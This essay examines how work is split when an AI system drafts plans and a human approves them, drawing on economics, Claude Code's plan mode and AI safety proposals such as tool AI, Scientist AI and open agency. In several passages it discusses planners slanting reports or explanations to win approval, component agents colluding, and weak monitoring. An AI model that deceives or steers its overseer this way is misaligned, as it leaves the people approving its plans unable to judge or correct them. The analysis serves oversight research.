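# AI systems that plan and humans who decide: how to divide the work

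## What is divided when an AI plans and a human decides?

When an AI plans and a human decides, the AI system gathers the facts, works out a course of action and writes it down, and a person or committee then accepts, changes or rejects the plan. Programmers already work this way with coding agents, which are AI programs that read, write and run software, and some scientists work this way with systems that propose hypotheses and experiments. The arrangement is attractive because a machine does the laborious preparation while a human keeps control over what happens. But "the AI plans and the human decides" leaves much of the division of work unspecified.

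Suppose a hospital has to move its patient records from an old system to a new one. An AI system reads the old database, the list of connected devices and the staff rosters. It works out which programs in the pharmacy and the laboratory depend on the old system, estimates how long each ward will need, and drafts a plan in which the wards move one at a time over twelve weeks and the pharmacy moves last. The hospital's IT director reads the draft and decides. The AI system is the *planner*, the party that gathers information and drafts the plan or the options. The director is the *overseer*, the human (or group of humans) who has the right to accept, change or refuse a plan. Economists call the overseer the principal and the planner the agent. *Approval* is the overseer's act of accepting a plan so that someone may carry it out.

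### Four steps of a decision

Long before AI planners existed, economists studied this division in large companies, which managers run and shareholders own. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) split a decision into four steps. These are initiation (drafting proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals to carry out), implementation (carrying out the chosen proposals), and monitoring (measuring how well the people who drafted and carried out the decision performed, and rewarding them accordingly). They call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control".

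In the hospital, the planner initiates and the director ratifies. The planner and staff probably share implementation, since the planner may run the programs that copy the records while staff train the nurses. Monitoring means checking whether allergy lists and prescriptions arrived intact, and the phrase "a human decides" doesn't specify who does this.

Fama and Jensen hold that whoever initiates and implements a decision should not also have sole power to ratify and monitor it. They argue that shareholders lose most from a bad decision, because they receive whatever is left after a company has paid everyone else, while the managers who made it may lose little. Such managers are more likely to act against the shareholders' interests, and contracts cannot fully prevent this because they cost money to write and enforce. A second party who can refuse proposals and measure results makes self-serving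 decisions harder to get through. Auditors apply the same rule when they recommend that a clerk who sends out bills should not also receive or record the payments.

The second party does not do everything because the manager often has what Fama and Jensen call specific information, which is detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on. It is easier to let the people who have that knowledge draft and execute, with a check on them, than to transfer the knowledge to someone trustworthy. The planner in the hospital is in the manager's position because it has been through the whole database and the director has not.

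Fama and Jensen allow an exception for small firms in which one or a few people hold all the relevant knowledge. Those people can both manage and control the firm if they also own it, because they bear the losses from their own mistakes. An AI planner has no such stake, so it loses nothing if the pharmacy has an outage on a Monday morning. Nonprofits are a better comparison, because nobody owns their surplus. Fama and Jensen expect management and control to be separate even in small nonprofits, where combining them would otherwise be more efficient.

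Their evidence is that corporations, professional partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits all put some kind of board or committee above the people who manage. This supports a claim about which arrangements survive among human managers, who have salaries and reputations to protect. A board can dismiss an executive or cut her pay. A hospital can withdraw an AI planner's permissions or replace it with another product, but it has no obvious equivalent of a pay cut, so the part of monitoring that relies on rewards applies poorly to AI planners.

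Monitoring carries over well to the case where an AI plans, but it is easy to lose. If the planner also writes the report on whether the records arrived intact, the director still ratifies the plan but no longer monitors the result. Something close to this is happening at the companies that build AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sorts AI development into execution, review and decision-making, and traces how far each has passed to AI agents. At Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, Claude writes more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Senior staff still make consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model. These figures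 come from what the company chose to publish, but they indicate that humans there still ratify decisions while AI systems do most of the monitoring.

Pistillo and colleagues also distinguish two parts of decision-making, authorization, which is close to ratification, and direction-setting, which is the choice of what to work on. Fama and Jensen don't list direction-setting separately. In the hospital, it is the choice to replace the record system, and to do it this year. A director who makes that choice shapes the plan before the planner starts drafting it.

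### How much of each step the machine does

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, divide the same work differently. They had long ranked automation on a single ten-level scale, from a human who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the human. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead grades four functions separately, so a system can score high on one and low on another. The functions are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying out the action.

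The hospital's planner scores high on gathering and analysis because it does nearly all of both. It scores in the middle on choice because it recommends and the director selects. Its score on action varies by task, from high for copying records to close to zero for teaching nurses the new screens.

Fama and Jensen's steps identify who has the right to do something, while the levels record who does the work. Neither scheme replaces the other. Initiation in Fama and Jensen's sense includes gathering, analysis and part of choosing, so a hospital could automate all of that and still correctly report that the director ratifies every plan. The four functions have no separate entry for checking the results afterwards. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. A director who used to walk round the wards and ask about their software,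 but now reads a document about them, has a different job but still has the same right to decide.

### Forms of the split

There are at least five ways for an AI to plan and a human to decide. They differ in what the human is allowed to do and in what happens if the human does nothing.

| Form | What the director receives | What the director may do | If the director does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
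| One plan to accept or refuse | A finished plan to move ward by ward | Say yes or no to the whole | The old system stays |
| A menu | Three routes: ward by ward, all in one weekend, or both systems side by side for a month | Pick one, or none | The old system stays |
| An editable plan | A draft | Strike, add or reorder steps, then approve | The old system stays |
| Approval of each step | A request before each ward moves | Allow or block that step | The move halts where it is |
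| Going ahead unless someone objects | A notice with a deadline | Object in time | The move begins |

Several of these have their own levels on the ten-level scale. At one of the lower levels, the computer offers a full set of alternatives. Further up, it suggests a single one. At the next level it carries out that suggestion if the human approves, and at the level after that it does so unless the human stops it within a limited time.

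As the table's last column shows, a busy director who never opens the file has in effect refused under the first three forms, but consented under the fifth. Under step-by-step approval, the effect of a refusal changes along the way. Refusing before the first ward moves leaves the hospital with a working old system, but refusing after the sixth leaves half its patients in one system and half in another, which may be worse than having either system alone.

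Real systems mix the forms. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) describes two research systems. In AutoResearchClaw, AI agents may move from stage to stage on their own except at designated checkpoints, where a human researcher controls whether the work continues. In the Virtual Lab, a human sets the research objective and can redirect the work through high-level feedback, while AI agents run the discussions in between. The paper treats the rights to propose, approve, redirect and stop as separate, so a participant may have one without the others. A "critic" agent, for example, can find a fault in a plan but have no power to halt it. A hospital that adds a second AI system to look for risks to patients would have to decide whether that system can stop a plan or only report its risks.

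Approval, whatever its form, gives a human control only if the plan cannot take effect without it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with a customer refund. A language model writes the words "process the refund", which is only information. A planning component adopts those words as its next step, which is a decision. A tool then runs with credentials that can move money, which is an action. Each of these events needs its own control. If a program passes the model's text straight to the tool as a command, all three happen in one step and nobody has a chance to refuse.

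### A working case: plan mode in a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, divides the work this way in its *plan mode*. According to *Choose a permission mode*, part of the product's documentation, once the user turns this mode on, Claude reads files and runs commands to explore the code but does not edit it. Because commands can also do damage, a second AI model reviews them by default during planning. Where that reviewer is unavailable, the user has to allow any command outside a fixed read-only set.

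Claude next writes the plan as an ordinary text file. A programmer who examined the tool in December 2025 reports in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* that built-in instructions lead the model through four phases: understand the request, design an approach, review the design against the user's intentions, and write the final plan. Under these instructions, the plan should be short enough to scan quickly and detailed enough to execute. It should also include only the approach Claude recommends, so the user may not see the alternatives Claude considered.

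Claude then presents the plan, and the user can respond in three ways. The user can approve it and let Claude proceed in "auto mode", in which the second model reviews actions in the user's place. The user can also approve the plan but require Claude to ask before each edit, or reject it and send Claude back to planning with a note on what to change. Before Claude proceeds, the user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor.

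Execution starts as soon as the user approves the plan. Approval ends plan mode and moves the session into whichever arrangement the user picked, so a single keystroke both accepts the plan and sets how closely the user will supervise its implementation. In the table's terms, plan mode offers an editable plan, with optional step-by-step approval. Users refuse 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so they seem to treat the two kinds of request differently. Any monitoring is up to the user, who can choose whether to compare the changed files with the old ones afterwards.

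In December 2025, Claude Code's plan mode relied on instructions to keep the model from acting while it planned. *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* reports that the tools for writing files stayed available during planning, and reports finding nothing to hold the model back except repeated reminders in its prompt. Anthropic now states that edits stay blocked until the user approves a plan, except in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks altogether. A software block and a reminder look the same to the user as long as the model complies. If it doesn't, only the block prevents it from editing files before the user approves the plan, which is the purpose of the approval step.

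### Authority, bias, veto and fallback

The director's signature shows who has *formal authority*, the recognised right to make the decision. *Real authority* is actual influence over the outcome, and it may lie with someone who has no formal authority. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modelled this distinction in 1997. If the director signs whatever the planner drafts, she has the formal authority but the planner has most of the real authority. Zheng and colleagues count human approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation. Otherwise, they write, approval risks becoming ceremonial.

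None of this would matter much if the planner and the overseer always wanted the same thing. *Bias*, which here implies neither malice nor prejudice, is the distance between what the planner's behaviour aims at and what the overseer wants. If the planner's training rewarded finishing projects on schedule, its plans may leave the nurses too little time to practise, even if every sentence in them is true.

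A *veto* is the right to refuse a plan but not to rewrite it. The director in the table's first row has only a veto. Its value depends on the *fallback*, which is what happens if she uses it. If the old system is sound and has years left on its support contract, she can refuse freely. If the contract runs out in June and the plan reaches her in May, refusing would soon leave her with an unsupported system, so she will probably accept faults in the planner's draft that she would have rejected in January.

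Splitting the work this way creates problems of information, attention and commitment. The planner has gone through material that the director has not, and the plan may include only part of it. The director has an afternoon to review a document based on thousands of records, so she cannot check them all. Either side may also later have reason to break a rule set at the start, such as the director's promise to read every plan before she signs it.

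## Why might keeping the decision with a human make AI safer?

The safety argument for dividing the work this way has three premises. The overseer can inspect a plan before it has effects, and so may catch a bad one. A plan that the overseer refuses does no harm. And a system that only proposes plans needs no lasting goals of its own, so it has no reason to slant its proposals or resist correction. If all of this holds, a hospital can use a powerful but imperfectly trained planner, because the planner's mistakes have no effect unless the director approves a plan that contains them.

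These premises can fail separately. A planner with goals of its own might still be safe to use if the director caught every bad plan. Even without such goals, a planner could give her a disastrous plan by mistake. The main proposals for safer AI of this kind differ mostly in which premise they rely on.

### Tool AI

Karnofsky (2012) made the best-known version of the argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell and was explaining why it would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit trying to work out what goals would be safe to give a superhuman AI. He objected that the institute had overlooked AI without goals. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called such a program a tool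 and contrasted it with an agent.

A tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a set of data D. The tool then explains the calculation to the user, including A's probable results and which other actions scored well, while the agent carries out A. If the code keeps the calculation separate from what follows it, a programmer can replace "execute" with "explain". Karnofsky thought this would probably be possible even for AI far more capable than people. The resulting program might misread a question and rank a poor option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to trick the user, since nothing in it aims at getting A done.

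The forum post *Tools versus agents* gives the hypothetical example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI finds two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and keep everyone young. An agent that scored the first plan higher would carry it out, whereas a human who saw both would reject it at once. But the human's decision is easy in this example because the fault is obvious from the plan itself.

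Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that much of the difficulty lies in what "explain" means. If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure a cancer, no reader can confirm just by thinking that the protein will fold as predicted. The planner therefore has to select one short explanation from many, and its designers have to specify what makes an explanation good. If they reward accurate beliefs in the reader, the planner may pick a harmful plan that is easy to describe accurately. If they reward outcomes that the reader would rate highly, a false explanation may score best because it gets the reader to act.

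Yudkowsky also pointed out that no planner can score every possible action. It has to search, so the plans the human sees depend partly on which ones are easy for its search to find. The hospital's planner might never generate the option of running both systems side by side, and its ranking of other routes wouldn't tell the director that this one had been missed.

A dangerous plan may look harmless to its reader even without any intent to deceive. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern repeats the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary may leave out the one drawback that matters to people, or present it in the most attractive light. Gwern adds that users check less as they come to trust the system, a problem that studies of human review have measured.

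Karnofsky, however, was comparing tools with agents. He imagined that the institute had built an agent with supposedly safe goals and that 100 experts had checked the safety argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because the agent would be acting on an untested theory. A tool lets people try part of a plan, see what happens and ask again. Yudkowsky's objections show that a tool needs much of the same careful design as an agent, but not that adding a reviewer makes matters worse. He conceded that he had made little progress in stating precisely what a human's approval adds.

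### Harm from a plan that nobody carries out

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of advanced AI by how much they do. An *oracle* answers questions. A *genie* carries out a command, then waits for the next one. A *sovereign* acts on an open-ended mandate without waiting for commands. A planner that only writes documents is a kind of oracle, while one that copies the hospital's records as soon as the director approves is closer to a genie that shows its plan first.

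An oracle can affect the world through the people who read its answers. Gwern, drawing on Bostrom's book, warns that an oracle might steer its users towards easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. It would also give great power to whoever was allowed to question it. Human approval doesn't protect other people if the person approving has bad intentions.

Some of these effects don't require the system to want anything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) discusses predictions that change the events they predict, such as an election forecast that influences the vote. Sometimes several different forecasts would each come true if announced. All of them would be accurate, so the system's choice among them in effect determines which future comes about. Suppose the hospital's planner reports that nurses will resist moving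 all the wards in one weekend. The director refuses that plan, but word of the report gets out, and nurses who had no opinion begin to object.

A planner may also do damage while gathering information. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints Karnofsky's proposed solution, which was to treat the tool's data as fixed. The tool might have a few safe ways to collect more, but otherwise it would describe the data it needed and people would collect it. They could relax this rule one domain at a time as the tool proved reliable. Claude Code's plan mode follows a similar rule.

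A human's refusal to approve a plan prevents harm only to the extent that the AI system can do nothing except write the plan, and the plan has little influence unless it is approved. The human also needs an acceptable alternative, because refusing a plan can itself cause harm.

### Planning without goals

An agent needs goals, an understanding of its situation, the ability to plan and some means of acting. One person usually has all four, but they can be divided between people. Someone who consults a life coach has the goals, the knowledge of his own life and the means to act, and gets only the plan from the coach. A patient who goes to a doctor for tests and follows the prescribed treatment at home gets both the plan and the understanding of the situation from the doctor.

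Like the patient, the hospital director supplies the goal and the authority, while the planner supplies most of the knowledge because it has read the database. She may not notice if a plan assumes the wrong number of infusion pumps, whereas the coach's client would notice at once if a plan wrongly assumed he had no children.

Planning for a goal does not require having it. Homeowners can work out how a burglar would get in so that they can buy better locks. This suggests that a planner could serve whatever goal its user supplies without having an ulterior motive. But it doesn't show that current training methods would produce such a planner, since a system might pick up aims by accident while learning to plan, or its developers might add them on purpose.

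Bengio and colleagues propose building a system without goals deliberately, and call it *Scientist AI*. In their analysis, dangerous agency requires intelligence, means of acting and goal-directedness. Their design keeps the intelligence, greatly restricts the means of acting and aims to eliminate the goals. One component, the world model, generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the available data D. Another takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates how probable Y is. Roughly, it averages over the theories T, giving each a weight according to how well the data support it:

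P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

For the hospital, X might be a migration in which the pharmacy moves last, and Y might be "some allergy lists will be lost". This question has only one correct probability given the data and the starting assumptions, so a perfectly trained system could not choose a different number to influence the director. The design also keeps no memory between questions, and it separates the claim that someone wrote a sentence from the claim that the sentence is true. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, users could ask about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no influence.

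The guarantee holds only if the neural network is optimised perfectly. Real networks only approximate this, and Bengio and colleagues treat the resulting errors as a central research problem. They also say that the possibility of agency emerging by accident needs more research. Scientist AI is still a research plan, so the case for its safety rests on these theoretical arguments, not on tests of a finished system.

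Even a planner that had no goals of its own would be easy to turn into an agent. A user could ask it how to achieve some goal, act on the answer, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues regard this as misuse and call for technical, security and legal barriers against it. But a director who approved every recommendation and reported back would have the same effect. Together, the planner and director would pursue the goal in the question without anyone examining the steps.

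Bengio and colleagues also want to use the system as a guardrail on other AI agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability exceeded a limit. It would be stricter when the estimate was uncertain. Suppose the hospital accepts a 1% chance of losing prescriptions, and the estimate for a plan is 0.6% but could plausibly be as high as 2%. A cautious guardrail would block that plan. Humans would decide how much risk to accept, and the guardrail would apply that limit to each plan.

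### Drexler's open agency model

The researcher Eric Drexler's *open agency* model relies less on any one system being free of goals. Several AI models draft different proposals, others criticise them, and humans choose with the critics' help. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan as a set of bounded tasks, each with a schedule, a budget and someone accountable for it. In Fama and Jensen's account, managers both draft and implement plans, but Drexler separates these two roles as well.

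In the hospital, three models might draft plans for migrating the records while others looked for risks to patients. Once the director had chosen a plan, a different agent would copy each ward's records, with a deadline and access only to that ward. Drexler expects this to make imperfect training less dangerous. The systems receive their goals as prompts, which people can change. Plans have to be clear enough for other components to carry out, so an overseer can reject any that are badly explained. Most drafts are never carried out. He thinks this approach suits tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug, which already involve many specialists and take months, and he accepts single agents for fast, narrow tasks such as driving.

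Drexler describes roles, and a single large AI model could fill all of them. If a hospital used copies of one model as both drafter and critic, the copies might share blind spots, so the hospital would have to arrange for the diversity that Drexler assumes.

Critics of the proposal object that a system made of many parts can still pursue goals of its own. Corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many parts, and outsiders find it hard to change what they do. A company of decent employees can do things that none of them would choose. The parts might also collude. Some of the advantages Drexler lists do not require several agents, since a developer can put a time limit and a budget on a single agent.

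Separating the components still gives people more places to intervene. They can read what passes between the drafter and the critic, replace one of them, or stop a task without shutting down everything else. But if the components can coordinate in ways the overseer cannot read, having many of them gives little protection.

Another objection is that a human's choice gives the planner little information. Picking one option out of N conveys at most log₂ N bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Approving or rejecting a single plan conveys at most 1 bit, and choosing among three routes about 1.6. One commenter on Drexler's model argued that nobody could read more than about four billion proposals, and that picking the best of them would convey only 32 bits, or 4 bytes, while a serious plan contains thousands of bytes. The commenter suggested that a human should instead compare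 two drafts at a time and have the planner revise them after each choice. The same four billion drafts would then yield two billion bits.

The calculation leaves out what the human told the planner beforehand. A two-page brief from the director contains far more than 32 bits, and training has already taught the planner a good deal about what people want. Bits also don't measure importance, so one refusal that keeps the pharmacy running may be worth more than a thousand comments on the timetable. But the objection is right that selection is a weak way of steering. If the planner has misunderstood the aim, all its options may share the mistake, and the director needs to edit a draft or send it back with comments. This feedback creates another risk if the planner learns from it, since training on approval can reward plans for pleasing the reader.

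### Checking plans against a formal model

In Drexler's version, someone still has to recognise a bad plan. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, David Dalrymple (davidad) proposes that software do much of this, after humans agree on a description of the world and on what must not happen in it. He wanted a system powerful enough to end the period in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

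AI systems would first help scientists write a mathematical model of the relevant parts of the world, and help the people affected state their requirements in the model's language. Humans would review both. Trial-and-error training inside the model would then produce a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation. A checking program would try to prove limits on how badly the policy could perform. The people affected would receive a report on the policy and on what would probably happen without it, and would decide together whether to deploy it. Once deployed, the policy would delegate short, time-limited tasks to narrower systems.

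Dalrymple does not assume that anyone can write down the one correct model. He uses a whole set of models, in the hope that at least one is close to reality, and wants a guarantee that holds across the set. In simplified form, the checker has to show that

P(harm | policy, M) ≤ ε for every model M in the set,

where ε is the largest risk that people will accept. A policy that relied on a hidden side effect would fail if even one model represented that effect, whether or not a human reader would have spotted it.

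The requirements do not have to capture everything people value. Kolly and Segerie, whose explanation of the plan was proofread by Dalrymple, give his example of protecting someone's hearing. Keeping the sound below 80 decibels is enough, and it takes no understanding of music. The hospital could similarly require that every patient's allergy record always stay available, without defining good care.

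Proving a plan safe in a model of the world is the most direct way to address plans that look harmless, but the proof depends on the model being complete enough. If the hospital's model omits that the pharmacy's label printers depend on the old database, the proof doesn't cover label printing. Kolly and Segerie think building a sufficient model of the world would be among the most ambitious scientific projects in history, though Dalrymple expects it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Kolly and Segerie report that methods for verifying neural networks could handle about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, but worked only in simple environments for systems that learn by trial and error. They also doubt that the leading AI companies would stop building larger models for a year or more while others completed the work.

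Dalrymple added a note in March 2024 calling this draft largely outdated. His Safeguarded AI programme replaced it, although he still regards that programme as an open agency architecture.

### Whether tools can compete with agents

All these proposals add some delay or work in return for safety. Gwern argues that users will not accept this trade-off for long, because agents are more useful and more intelligent than tools.

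The first part of Gwern's argument is that a slow step limits a fast process. Suppose the planner needs eight days to draft the migration and the hospital's director needs two to review it. Removing the review would cut the total from ten days to eight. If a better planner drafts the same document in an hour, the process takes 49 hours, 48 of them for review, and removing the review would make it 49 times faster. As planners get faster, the hospital could speed up the process by a larger factor by dropping the director. Gwern's own examples include high-frequency trading, where a firm cannot wait for a person to approve each order.

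The human may also stop improving the result. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with computer assistance. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mainly picked among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games. But chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so a program's superiority is easy to show. A hospital director may be worse than the planner at scheduling but still know better which delays are acceptable.

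Gwern also argues that learning to act improves planning itself. An agent can do everything a tool can, since it can choose to communicate and do nothing else. Given enough data to learn when acting helps, the best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can also choose what to learn from. In one idealised problem, a learner that picks its own examples needs on the order of log(1/ε) examples to reach an error rate of ε, while one given random examples needs on the order of 1/ε. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is roughly ten examples instead of a thousand. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, reached professional strength by predicting human moves but became superhuman by playing against itself.

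Most of these actions take place inside a computation or a game. AlphaGo had to make moves to learn, but it needed no authority beyond the board. A planner could likewise choose which records to study and practise migrations in a simulation while the director kept the final decision. Dalrymple's design trains its policies in much the same way. Gwern's point about intelligence is therefore a stronger objection to the hope for a planner without goals than to human approval. Bengio and colleagues reject even the first objection, arguing that a system could design good experiments from probabilities alone, but they have yet to build one that competes with the best agents.

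Karnofsky anticipated that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He argued that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore theories about safe goals, so the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That may be right, but it means the safety of tools depends on enforcement as well as design.

*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* examines how the 2012 dispute turned out. The first widely capable language models gave some support to each side. They answered questions and took no actions, as Karnofsky had expected of advanced AI. But they could also imitate agents after learning only to predict text, which Gwern takes as a sign that agency is hard to keep out of such systems. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the leading companies as increasingly focused on general-purpose agents. By 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's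 code, and a second model reviewed Claude Code's individual actions by default.

A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's essay in 2012 described the same progression in his own work. He would write a program that answered a question, and once it did so reliably, he would let it act with as little human input as possible. So far, people have handed over mainly small, frequent actions, where waiting for a person would slow the work most, and not decisions such as whether to release a model. Claude Code's plan mode still works like the tool Karnofsky described, but it is a setting within an agent, and the user can leave it by approving a single plan.

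## How much of what the AI knows reaches the human?

An overseer who makes the final decision has to base it on what the planner tells her. If the planner has a slightly different goal from hers, she has reason to discount its reports, and it then has reason to adjust them. Economists have calculated how much information still gets through. Their results favour letting the better-informed party decide more often than one might expect, but they depend on assumptions that AI planners may not meet.

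### The cheap-talk model

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows the facts and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. The messages are *cheap talk*, meaning statements that don't themselves affect the sender's payoff and that the receiver cannot check. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. In every equilibrium of the model, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reports only which range contains the true one.

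Suppose the hospital will run the old and new record systems side by side before switching the old one off. The right length is between 0 and 100 days and depends on the state of the data, which only the planner has read. To the director, every length is equally likely. Call the right length x, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the length she chooses a. Her loss is (a − x)², so an error of 20 days produces four times the loss of an error of 10. The planner's loss is (a − (x + b))², where b is its bias. With b = 0.1, it aims for 10 days more than she would want, perhaps because its training penalised lost records but not the cost of running two systems.

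The planner cannot credibly report an exact figure. If the director took every figure at face value, the planner would report 50 days when the right figure was 40. She knows its bias, so she would subtract 10, and the planner would then do better to report 60.

The planner can credibly report a range, because exaggerating would then push the director's response well past the planner's target. With b = 0.1, the planner can distinguish "under 30 days" from "30 days or more". The director responds with the middle of the range, which is 15 days or 65. If 20 days are right, the planner aims at 30. Reporting truthfully gets it 15 days, which is closer to 30 than 65 is, so it has no reason to exaggerate. If exactly 30 days are right, it aims at 40, which is 25 days from either response, so neither report is better for it.

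Ottaviani (2000) works through this case in *The Economics of Advice*, a paper about financial advisers who earn commission. The planner has to be indifferent at every boundary between ranges, and this makes each range wider than the one before it by 4b. The extra widths add up to 2N(N − 1)b, so the largest possible number of ranges is the largest whole number N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With that many ranges, the director's average loss is

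1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss she would have if all the ranges were equally wide, and the second is the additional loss from their unequal widths. For b = 0.1, two ranges fit because 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4, but three do not because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.1 = 1.2. Her loss is then 1/48 + 0.01, or about 0.031. A director who learned nothing would choose 50 days every time and lose 1/12, or about 0.083.

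### Taking advice or letting the planner decide

If the director lets the planner choose the length, it always chooses x + b and she loses b². The table compares that loss with what she loses when she chooses the length herself after hearing the planner's advice.

| Bias b | Ranges the planner can report | Average loss if the director decides on advice | Average loss if the planner decides |
|---|---|---|---|
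| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.09 |

With a bias of 10 days, the director loses about three times as much by keeping the decision as by letting the planner decide. With a bias of 1 day, both losses are small, but the loss from keeping the decision is 33 times as large. From b = 0.25 (25 days) upwards, a single range covers the whole scale, so the planner's report gives her no information. Letting it decide is still better until b reaches about 0.289. Above that, she does better to decide for herself. At b = 0.3, for example, she should ignore the planner and choose 50 days.

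Delegation does so well because a planner that decides uses all its information and is wrong by the same small amount each time. A director who decides on the planner's advice is right on average, but when b = 0.1 she can miss by as much as 35 days in the wider range. The coarse reports leave both sides worse off than delegation, since the planner also does better by its own objective when it decides. The director would do better still by letting the planner decide within a limit, provided she could commit to it.

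Dessein concluded in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that a principal does better to delegate to a better-informed agent than to take its advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty about the situation. He also found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. A planner that expects refusals has reason to adjust its proposals to win approval, and the proposals then reveal less of what it knows.

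The finding about vetoes depends on what the agent would do without one. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* (Marino, 2007) describes a model in which a veto beats delegation at any feasible level of conflict, provided that the veto makes the agent drop poor projects it would otherwise carry out and that such projects are common enough. If the hospital's planner would carry out many weak plans without a veto, the director may gain from having one even if she seldom uses it.

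### Unknown and extreme bias

The standard case assumes that the director knows b, but she is unlikely to know it for an AI planner, because even its developers only partly understand how training produced its aims. Not knowing b can help her. Suppose the planner is equally likely to aim 10 days too high or 10 days too low. If it reports 50 days, the truth is either 40 or 60, so her best choice is to take the report at face value and choose 50. Ottaviani shows that she then does better to keep the decision, as long as she never chooses fewer than 10 days or more than 90. She loses about 0.0087 on average, against 0.01 if the planner decides. But this works only if the possible biases cancel out. If she suspects that training favoured longer periods, exact reports are no longer credible.

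An AI planner may also advise thousands of hospitals without knowing how each director reads its reports. Ottaviani considers an adviser some of whose clients follow every recommendation literally. If half the directors do so and b = 0.1, the planner can add 20 days to every figure. The careful directors subtract 20 and learn the exact truth, while the trusting ones run both systems 20 days too long and lose 0.04. If the planner knew that every director was trusting, it would add only 10 days and they would lose 0.01. The planner adds more as the share of careful directors grows, so teaching some directors to be sceptical can hurt the others. Ottaviani suspects that this result may no longer hold if the chosen length must stay within the original scale.

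Mistakes by the planner have much the same effect as bias. If its reading of the data is correct 80% of the time and worthless otherwise, each range has to be wider than the previous one by 4b/0.8 instead of 4b. With b = 0.1, the ranges become 0 to 25 days and 25 to 100. If the planner is right less than 40% of the time, it can't convey anything at this bias. Delegation still beats advice whenever the advice is informative, since the errors make both worse.

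Extreme bias is a more serious problem, because even a small chance of it can make delegation the worse choice. In the standard case, letting the planner decide never reduces the director's loss by more than 1/48, or about 0.021, whatever the bias, but the harm it can do grows with the square of the bias and has no limit. Suppose the director is 97% sure that the bias is 5 days but sees a 3% chance that the planner would run both systems 200 days too long. Her average loss from delegating is then about 0.12, compared with 0.083 if she ignores the planner.

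Squared error also understates the harm from bad decisions that nobody can undo. If a plan erased the old database, the hospital could not correct the mistake next month. When one error could force the hospital to close, or do even worse damage, the average error over many ordinary decisions is a poor measure of the risk.

But Dessein's condition compares conflict with uncertainty, and more capable planners increase the uncertainty because they may work on problems the overseer knows very little about. If the right length could lie anywhere between 0 and 1,000 days, a bias of 10 days is only 0.01 of the range, and her expected loss is 33 times as large with advice as with delegation. Her ignorance makes delegation attractive, but it also makes it harder for her to tell whether the bias really is 10 days.

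### Plans that the overseer can only accept or refuse

Many overseers either accept or reject a proposal. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) models this choice, with examples such as a loan officer who passes mortgage applications to a bank's underwriters. A project is good or bad, and the agent (here, the loan officer) sees an imperfect signal of which it is. Both sides get nothing if the project is rejected, and both lose the same amount if a bad project is accepted. Both gain from a good one, but the agent gains an extra b and so leans towards acceptance.

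Suppose half of all migration plans are good. A good plan is worth 1 to the director and a bad one loses her 1.5. Without advice she would refuse them all, because each one she accepted would lose her 0.25 on average. The planner gives each plan a score s between 0 and 1. Good plans have scores with density 2s, and bad ones have scores with density 2(1 − s), so plans with higher scores are more likely to be good. If the director could see the scores, she would accept plans from 0.6 upwards. A planner that has the same payoffs plus an extra 0.5 for each good plan recommends them from 0.5 upwards.

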